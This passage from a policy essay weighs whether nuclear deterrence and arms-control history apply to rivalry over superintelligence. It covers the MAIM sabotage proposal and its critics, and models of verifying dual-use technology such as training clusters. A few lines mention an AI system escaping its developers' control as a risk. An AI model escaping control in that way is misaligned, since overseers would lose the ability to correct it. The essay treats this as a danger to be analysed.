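*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, makes the fullest case for applying the same logic to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, where Adam Khoja is a researcher. He also edits AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the reply and two of the critiques discussed below.

Their argument starts from what states fear:

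1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, could develop new weapons faster than anyone else. It might even be able to disarm its nuclear rivals.
2. No promise of restraint would reassure those rivals. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American assurance that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.
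3. Rivals would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival. Even allies might, because the developer could lose control of its AI.
4. Rivals could do something about it. The most advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and too hot to put underground easily, the laboratories have weak security, and the chips come through a fragile supply chain.
5. Rivals would threaten sabotage, whether or not any government had adopted MAIM as a doctrine.

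The claims about what superintelligence could do and how easily rivals could sabotage it are specific to AI. The other claims would apply to any technology that could give one state a decisive advantage.

The distrust behind this argument is also a problem for it. A state that cannot believe a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully may also doubt a promise to end sabotage once it halts its own project. This is Pauly's assurance dilemma again, and Hendrycks and Khoja say little about how to solve it.

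They explain that the comparison with MAD was a teaching device, and that the closer parallel is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by preemption. If Iran is the model, the record of sanctions, sabotage and strikes is more relevant than the long standoff between the superpowers.

That record gives their proposal only mixed support, because the strikes of June 2025 also led to inspectors losing access. And unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

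Hendrycks and Khoja set a fairly modest standard for success. MAIM would have to hold off the most dangerous projects only for some years, until states could move to a system based on verification. They also think many critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. States with poor intelligence about each other might attack too early or by mistake even if nobody had proposed a deterrence regime. In their view, agreed steps of escalation and regular talks would make this danger more manageable.

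This is a claim about what would happen without MAIM, and MAIM's value depends heavily on it. Even an unreliable deterrence regime could be an improvement on a race in which frightened governments sabotage each other without warning, but if the alternative is ordinary commercial and scientific competition, announcing threats could create a new danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would agree to a voluntary halt only if they could detect violations and stop them, and that the threat of sabotage would let them do the latter. This is plausible, but their essay offers no historical example of threatened sabotage leading to such an agreement.

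### AI rivals will still be nuclear powers

The political scientist James Fearon makes a different argument for the relevance of nuclear evidence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely to free any country from its vulnerability to nuclear attack. AGI usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, though Fearon's use of the term also includes superintelligence.

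A state could escape that vulnerability only by destroying a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or by stopping nearly all of those launched in return. Fearon doubts that AGI could make either possible. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success.

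The defender could also make the problem harder without AGI of its own. It could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A near-perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to deliver bombs in other ways, perhaps by smuggling them into the country. Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences.

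Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders, although nuclear weapons might then be a fairly minor concern. He objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against every imaginable threat.

Fearon uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons do for a weak state. It has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has been unable to coerce it into disarming. By the same reasoning, a country that grew enormously rich through AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker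 side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger one.

If Fearon is right, part of the nuclear evidence applies to an AI rivalry without any analogy between AI and the bomb. A dispute between the United States and China over AI would still be a dispute between nuclear powers, so research on how nuclear powers threaten each other would cover it. Kroenig's 20 crises are evidence of this kind, although no one has observed a crisis over an AI project. Other questions still require an analogy, such as how long sabotage would delay a training run or whether inspectors could verify a halt.

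Fearon thinks the prospect of AGI justifies neither an intensive arms race nor preemptive attacks, and he does not defend MAIM. He worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and about campaigns that destroy public trust. His argument also weakens the motive that MAIM depends on, because a state that can still destroy its rival's cities has less reason to treat the rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and less reason to risk a war by sabotaging it.

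Governments might disagree. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A state that wrongly expected a disarming strike could still attack first. Fearon himself accepts that smaller improvements in first-strike capability could set off an arms race or make a crisis more dangerous.

### The differences are too great

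Critics of the transfer have several separate arguments, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer some of them better than others.

#### Halting may cost as much as being attacked

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, was published in March 2025, the same month as the paper it answers. Its central objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or a rival destroys it. A rival's threat to destroy the project therefore gives the state little reason to halt.

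Suppose that finishing the project is worth 100 to a state, that continuing takes resources worth 10, and that sabotage succeeds with probability *p*. Continuing is then worth (1 − *p*) × 100 − 10 on average, and halting is worth 0, so the state does better to halt only if sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to succeed. If successful sabotage also caused damage worth 50 outside the project, the threshold would fall to 60 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a threat aimed only at the project has to be extremely reliable, while a threat of wider harm does not.

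*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this as a choice between denial and punishment. Denial deters an action by making it likely to fail, and punishment deters it by threatening retaliation even if it succeeds. MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, expects sabotage mostly to delay projects, because developers can restart a training run from an earlier saved version and shut off machines before an attack spreads. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, covert sabotage slowed both countries' projects without stopping them. If sabotage only delays projects, MAIM would have to rely on punishment, with a greater risk of war.

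Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a state determined to continue. The threats could steer it away from the most alarming methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and force it to spend money on protection. A state that protected its project and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. In the calculation above, spending on protection raises the cost of continuing, which favours halting, but it also lowers the chance that sabotage will succeed, which favours continuing. The overall effect could favour either choice.

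In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the rest of RAND's case. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might also be able to block the attack, so each side would be tempted to hurry. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

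#### MAIM lacks the conditions that made MAD work

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare nuclear deterrence with mutual sabotage of AI condition by condition. They list seven features that they believe made nuclear deterrence effective.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond |
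| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | States may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Surviving ability to retaliate | Very likely | Unknown |
| Success of the response | Very likely | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild |
| Control | Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape its developers' control |
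| Mutual understanding | Both sides know how the system works | Governments do not yet operate on these principles |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this comparison judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. A saboteur acts before the rival finishes its project and so does not need forces that can survive a first strike. The target also does not need to know who was responsible, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever might carry it out.

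The reply works well for surviving forces and partly for attribution. Anonymous sabotage can make a project look less promising, but as Stuxnet showed, a target cannot bargain with an attacker that does not identify itself. The reply works much less well for red lines, visibility and the chance of success, because a saboteur still has to know when to act and expect the attack to work.

Wildeford and Delaney also argue that the target could deter the sabotage. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader who took this seriously might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same policy to show that a threat can deter even when nobody knows exactly where the red line is. But if the policy has protected the American power grid from cyberattack, as they suggest,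 it might protect American data centres as well. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI strengthens this objection.

Commentators also disagree about whether superintelligence would bring dominance. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that once AI does all AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability.

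#### Rivals may not see the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of the reasoning behind MAIM but thinks that states would struggle to observe each other's progress. His article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence. Or the United States might miss a new way of designing AI models and fail to respond to a real threat.

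Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips and data centres are imperfect measures of progress, because better algorithms can achieve more with less hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that cost much less than its American counterparts.
- Progress may come in bursts that are too quick for intelligence agencies to follow.
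- Many laboratories are working on advanced AI, often at several sites.
- Spying to monitor a rival's progress looks very similar to spying to steal its research.

If both sides know they could miss a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack early and knows the other does too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also expect inspections to improve visibility. MIRI finds the appeal to inspections circular, because a state must know when a rival has crossed the line before it can make a useful threat, but under MAIM it needs the threat to obtain the inspections that would provide that knowledge.

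One solution, which MIRI favours, is to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because outsiders can observe these more easily. But an early limit would also delay many harmless and beneficial uses of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence for states to respond.

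Nuclear activity was not always easy to observe either. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, the United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test because aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive particles. Some senior officials still refused to believe it. American planners also missed sites in Iraq. Arnold's objection therefore concerns a difference of degree, though possibly a large one, since an AI breakthrough would leave no radioactive trace.

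#### Nonproliferation needs something to withhold

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue against a different use of the nuclear comparison, the proposal for an "IAEA for AI".

They describe the nonproliferation regime as an export cartel. Its members control plutonium and enriched uranium, so they can supply states that want nuclear power and refuse those that want weapons. They argue that AI has no equivalent to these materials. Advanced chips come closest, because a few companies dominate their design and manufacture, but smugglers have already moved large numbers of them into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Once developers have trained a model, others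 can also copy it.

Horowitz and Kahn add that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Governments therefore cannot identify a single moment when a rival acquires the technology.

Their argument weakens the case for a lasting limit more than the case for threatening sabotage, because a nonproliferation regime has to keep a technology from many states for decades, while a saboteur has to disrupt one project. They also concede that superintelligence, if it is possible, might give its creator a lasting advantage. MAIM addresses that case, so the two sides disagree less than the article's title suggests.

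### Concepts and warnings, but no effect sizes

People can also learn from nuclear history without assuming that an AI rivalry would turn out the same way. Hatz reaches roughly this position in the review introduced earlier. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. She included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She sorted the 43 that qualified into four subjects: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

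The works include all three uses of the analogy that Hatz describes. Stafford and colleagues, for example, borrow concepts by combining the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. Their model suggests that spending more on safety could increase the overall risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

Other researchers look to the nuclear era for warnings. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. He concluded that rivals would probably learn the key ideas behind powerful AI even under wartime security, so developers should not leave safety research until the last moment. Boudreaux and colleagues examined the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American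 dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to reject AI proposals that would do the same.

Some of the boldest proposals for AI also have nuclear precedents. Governments in the 1940s seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, and Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea for AI.

None of these uses of the evidence provides an estimate of how much a threat changes the chance that a state halts its project or accepts a limit. Hatz repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's caution that the early history of nuclear control is a single case, and Ord's caution that nobody can observe how it would have gone otherwise. Such evidence can still support a valuable warning. Ord's study, for example, gives a laboratory good reason to take spies seriously, even though it cannot give the probability of a leak.

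The review is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether they should. Hatz excluded works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI. Someone who thought nuclear history had little to teach would be less likely to write a work that qualified, so it is not very surprising that most of the included works describe the comparison as useful.

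#### Other lessons from the same Cold War

Mazarr draws almost the opposite lesson from the Cold War than *Superintelligence Strategy* does. He attributes the nuclear peace to both sides knowing that they could not escape retaliation by striking first. He thinks a standing threat to attack a rival's AI projects would reverse that logic.

Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI projects, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. It would hide, disperse and protect its AI facilities so that nobody could expect to disable them.

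Mazarr's approach depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small advances in different fields. There would then be no single moment when one country gained complete dominance or the other had a reason to attack. He accepts that this could change if leaders came to believe a decisive threshold was near.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) also draws on developments that stabilised the superpower rivalry. It recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or slow it down. If it worked, it could prevent a war without producing any negotiated limit on AI.

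These strategies conflict with MAIM over whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want the projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and they fear that a race between hidden, heavily protected projects would lead to panic. Mazarr wants to protect the projects so that attacking them looks pointless.

Both sides can find support in the Cold War, because nuclear stability depended on exposed cities as well as protected weapons. The superpowers agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to leave most of their territory undefended, while they hid their missiles in submarines so that an enemy could not destroy them. MAIM treats data centres like the cities, as hostages that encourage restraint, whereas Mazarr treats them more like the submarines. Data centres do not fit either role very well, since they may support both a country's civilian economy and the project its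 rival fears.

Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller expect resilience to have a stabilising effect on AI rivals because it had one on nuclear rivals. They are therefore claiming more than someone who uses nuclear history only for concepts and warnings. They do not say how large the effect would be, but their argument requires it to be stabilising in both cases, just as Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires deterrence to work in the same direction in both.

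### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few questions on which the same people take recognisably different sides.

The same AI can serve civilian and military purposes, and this dual use makes it hard to threaten only dangerous projects. Horowitz and Kahn consider AI too general for nuclear-style controls, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" where inspections would expose too many military and economic secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja hope states can avoid this problem by threatening only one activity, an intelligence recursion, but outsiders would need to be able to distinguish a recursion from ordinary AI research.

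Whether the evidence applies also depends on the target. Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, China does not rely on American protection. The history of strikes and sanctions is a reasonable guide if China is more like Iran than like the Soviet Union, but crises between nuclear powers are a better one if its nuclear arsenal matters most, as Fearon's argument implies. Neither group of cases includes a target whose most important projects belonged to competing private companies.

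Hendrycks and Khoja's argument also assumes that advanced AI will keep depending on large data centres and that a recursion will take months or longer, which would give a saboteur a target and enough time to attack it. Arnold doubts both assumptions. Mazarr expects progress to be slow enough that no one would have a good moment to attack, so slow progress does not necessarily favour MAIM.

People who agree about the technology may still disagree about how much they can learn from the few cases in which coercion led to a negotiated limit. Someone who expects general strategic pressures to shape what states do will learn more from those cases than someone who thinks the outcomes depended on particular leaders and offers.

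Each side chooses its comparison partly according to what it thinks MAIM is. Wildeford and Delaney compare it with MAD, because *Superintelligence Strategy* presented it as a counterpart to MAD, and conclude that it falls short. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the comparison with Iran. This avoids some of those objections, but coercion has a disappointing record against programmes already under way. Mazarr also uses the comparison with MAD, but draws from it an argument for protecting AI projects from attack.

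## Civilian and military use of the same technology

Almost every technology that armed forces use also has civilian uses, yet states have limited some of these technologies. Inspectors visit nuclear power stations, and the superpowers limited long-range missiles while similar rockets were carrying satellites into orbit. So AI's dual use does not by itself make the nuclear evidence irrelevant. But a limit on a technology is much harder to verify if inspections would reveal too much about its other uses.

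### Why inspections can reveal too much

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to arm. They seldom agree, and the usual explanation is that each expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state could remove this fear by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors may also discover its weaknesses.

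Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. In each round:

1. The monitoring state either acts against its rival, for example with sanctions, strikes or an arms build-up of its own, or offers to settle whatever they are disputing.
2. The rival decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ.
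4. If the investment fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the rival is open.

A deal saves both sides the costs of arming and conflict. The monitoring state can offer its rival up to the whole saving, *S*, as a reward for compliance and withdraw it on discovering that the rival has cheated. The rival has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

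Here *G* is how much better it is to become newly armed than to be caught, and δ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, because cheating is discovered either when it succeeds or when monitors catch it. The right side is what a cheater can expect to gain.

If *S* is 20, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and λ is 10 percent, and we ignore the discount, monitors need at least a 17 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt in each round. If λ doubles to 20 percent, they need at least a 44 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a technology that a state can develop quickly requires closer monitoring.

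Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum level of openness, above which the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If that maximum were 40 percent in the example, a deal would be possible with the slower technology but not with the faster one.

In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, however decisive the weapon and however strong the temptation to cheat. So the prospect of dominance would not rule out an agreement on superintelligence. But the model assumes that the two sides can divide whatever they are disputing. A state that expected to dominate the world could demand nearly all of it in return for restraint, and its rival might see little point in such a bargain.

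Coe and Vaynman test the theory in three settings, whose arms races account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The first is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. To be sure that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the programmes. The office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq mostly obstructed inspections at these sites, although it had suspended the programmes by 1996.

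This is another possible reason Saddam refused to cooperate, besides the expectation of permanent sanctions that Pauly emphasises. Coe and Vaynman also argue that, without the trade-off, full inspections would have satisfied the United States and prevented the 2003 war. This claim is less convincing, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found another reason to continue.

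Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but could not agree to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could see it, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and monitoring them would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". It feared that France would then lose faith in British protection.

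While negotiating a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used a narrower method. Inspectors had access to one missile factory, where a sensor at the exit could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Negotiators found this less revealing method even though the physical technology had barely changed since the first proposal.

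### Four kinds of dual-use technology

Four years later, Vaynman and Volpe asked in *Dual Use Deception* which technologies make this trade-off most severe. They describe each technology by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how developers make it, how users deploy it and how quickly it can switch from one use to the other. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated.

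Low distinguishability means that monitors have to look more closely. High integration means that they learn more about other things when they do. Together, the two properties produce four zones:

| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Examples | Limits that states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | Long-range rockets after 1970; early spacecraft | Agreements in both cases |
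| Detection constraint | Low | Low | Nuclear and chemical technology; rockets before 1970 | Agreements in 3 of 6 cases, including two with intrusive inspections |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements in all 16 cases, usually with restricted inspections or none |
| Dead zone | Low | High | Cyber weapons, modern drones, spacecraft after 1970 | One agreement in 5 cases, without verification |

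The data cover 24 technologies, five of which changed enough to count as separate cases in two periods, making 29 cases. Three of the 16 agreements in the disclosure zone were terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, and many of the others restrict only a few uses of a weapon. Still, states agreed to some kind of limit in all 18 cases with high distinguishability and in only 4 of the 11 with low distinguishability. Wide use of a technology, as with aircraft, did not prevent agreement as long as outsiders could recognise the military versions. The evidence that integration has an additional effect comes mainly from comparing the 11 low-distinguishability cases with one another.

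A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and most of the process looks the same in both cases. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted intrusive inspections because nuclear facilities are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, for example, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal secrets from their civilian nuclear industry, but they raised no concern about wider military secrets. They also saw an advantage in proving to the Soviet Union that they were not building a bomb.

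In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) take almost the opposite view, writing that there are "hard lines" between the peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, because a power station can run on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The two accounts are compatible if they refer to different equipment. An ordinary reactor running on imported fuel is fairly easy to recognise as civilian, but an enrichment plant is not. Nuclear agreements have benefited from this difference by concentrating inspections on a few sensitive processes and leaving much of the civilian industry alone. Klyman and Piliero believe that AI has no comparable process, because the same model that helps chemists design drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

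Isolating a nuclear programme protects the rest of the country from inspectors, but they can still expose the programme itself. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that inspections can help a rival target nuclear sites. West Germany could tolerate this risk, but Iran now has more reason to fear it.

The history of rockets raises a different problem in applying the theory. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The United States wanted to inspect both missile sites and space centres, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both, but the Soviet Union refused. In the 1970s they agreed to limit missiles without on-site inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the rockets, because by then the military ones were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger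 and visibly different. Both changes happened at around the same time, so one failure followed by one success cannot show how much each contributed. This matters for an AI agreement because the first explanation implies a need for better sensors, while the second implies a need to separate military from civilian systems.

### Two failures in the dead zone

Conditions at first favored arms control for satellites. Early spacecraft had few functions, and American analysts could usually work out what each Soviet one was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for inspections, because the United States trusted its own intelligence to detect a violation.

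Space technology then changed in both respects. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armies had started to use satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses had started to use them for shipping and surveying. The superpowers discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, in the early 1980s and again later in the decade, but failed to reach an agreement each time. In the first round, the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that the necessary inspections could expose American military secrets and harm civilian uses of space.

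Vaynman and Volpe take this as strong support for their theory, and the quarrel over the Shuttle fits it closely. But governments also had other reasons to keep these weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan’s Strategic Defense Initiative* says that Gerald Ford approved a new anti-satellite programme in his last 48 hours in office. The Federation of American Scientists, which favoured limits, wrote in 1983 that the talks of 1978–79 had given some sign that a useful agreement might be possible. An administration that wants a weapon can easily emphasise the difficulty of verifying a ban, so its report to Congress is better evidence that the problem existed than that it decided the outcome.

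The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only agreement in the dead zone. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but its drafters deliberately left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections and biotechnology was spreading through laboratories and companies around the world. The United States had already decided to end its own biological weapons programme and saw little military value in cheating. The Soviet Union saw more value in it and secretly built a large programme in violation of the treaty. Negotiators later tried to add a verification protocol, but the attempt failed in the early 2000s, partly because biotechnology companies wanted to protect their research.

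The convention shows that rivals can sign an agreement on a technology in the dead zone. Talks about limits, the third link in the chain, produced a treaty, but the fourth link failed because no one could check compliance. Counting signed treaties would therefore misclassify the convention as a success.

Biotechnology also shows a weakness in the classification. Vaynman and Volpe give modern biotechnology and chemical technology the same codes: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals in the detection zone, where states agreed to intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. They explain in their appendix that the chemical industry was mature, closely regulated and had few secrets left to lose, while biotechnology companies were making valuable discoveries. This explanation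 is sensible, but it draws on what happened in the negotiations. Someone with only the codes could not have predicted which industry would accept inspectors. Frontier AI companies resemble biotechnology companies in this respect, because much of their value lies in unpublished research.

### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control military AI will fail. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike from the outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. States would refuse to show that code to rivals, because it might reveal how other weapons and commercial products work.

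The forecast follows reasonably well from the theory but is not a finding from the data. Vaynman and Volpe's sample includes only weapons and the platforms that carry them. It excludes components such as microprocessors, enabling technologies such as electricity, support systems, and means of production. In their later chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they describe AI as an enabling technology much like electricity, so AI as they describe it would not be in the sample.

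Vaynman and Volpe's reason for excluding semiconductors and high-performance computers makes it less certain that their theory applies to AI. Both technologies would have low distinguishability and high integration, and no treaty limits either, so including them would have appeared to strengthen the theory. Vaynman and Volpe considered this misleading because states had little to gain from mutual limits on such technologies. If AI threatened both superpowers with domination or disaster, they would have much more to gain from a limit. The absence of a treaty on computers is therefore poor evidence about what states would do if they feared AI.

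How to classify AI also depends on what a treaty would cover:

- AI as a whole is closest to electricity, and no one has a realistic way to limit it.
- AI for attacking computer networks would count as a cyber weapon. Cyber weapons are in the dead zone, and states have discussed limits on them without agreeing any.
- A project to build superintelligence might be more like a uranium enrichment plant. Vaynman and Volpe count the production of bomb material as part of nuclear technology, even though they exclude means of production in general. If superintelligence is the dangerous capability, the largest data centres are arguably its production sites.

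Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) concerns bids for AI dominance, which could come from a commercial laboratory with no military contract. Whether an AI system is military or civilian would then be the wrong test for identifying such a bid.

Vaynman and Volpe now propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. This solution has the same problem. Separate hardware or isolated networks might make AI-enabled weapons easier to limit, as missile silos did for rockets, but would not reassure a government that feared a civilian project.

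States could also limit both civilian and military uses, so that they would not need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1930s could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could probably have verified such a ban, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A ban on all very large training runs would similarly sacrifice some useful AI to make violations easier to recognise. Its appeal would depend on how much useful AI needs runs of that size.

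Even if AI does belong in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe's dataset can suggest where limits are hard to verify, but not whether a threat makes a limit more or less likely in that zone or any other. The instructions for coding each case cover the technology's properties, the attempts to limit it and the security risks of observing it, but not whether one side threatened the other or sabotaged its programme.

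### Visible data centres and better monitoring

The strongest reason to doubt that frontier AI is in the dead zone is that developers train it in large industrial facilities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because outsiders can detect and count chips and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. In a 2023 study comparing verification for AI with nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying limits on AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips could become as manageable as those nuclear inspectors have dealt with.

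Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, is more cautious in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He places training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and extensive cooling. But a satellite image of the building does not show what the chips are doing, and the same cluster might run a commercial product, a scientific project and an intelligence programme.

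Daley considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. To confirm that a run was below the threshold, monitors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. They could also learn from the answers how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

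Better technology does not necessarily solve this. An AI system that is good at spotting a forbidden training run would also be good at extracting secrets from the same records, and a rival could store the records and analyse them again with the better systems of the future. Daley describes a loop:

1. Fearing what a rival might infer, each state restricts the information that it provides.
2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
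3. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which makes both states more afraid of spying.

He adds that technical evidence alone cannot determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from seismology. Later that year the two countries signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

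In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a better monitoring system raises the chance of detection for a given amount of access, but may also reduce how much access a state can safely give. Whether there is more or less room for a deal depends on which effect is larger. Daley gives good reasons why the second could be larger, but he does not measure either. His argument is also weaker for monitoring that needs no cooperation. Satellites made it easier to count Soviet missiles without the Soviets offering inspections, and a state cannot avoid that kind of observation by rejecting a treaty.

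Daley's main remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected and kept. The sensor at the missile factory did something similar in 1987. Some chips might be able to prove how much computing they had done without revealing the details, but Daley warns that no one has shown this would work against the intelligence service of a major power.

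### How integration changes a threat

The integration of civilian and military uses affects the threat as well as the agreement that is supposed to follow it. The analysis below is mostly inference, because the nuclear cases involved isolated facilities and no equivalent campaign has taken place against AI.

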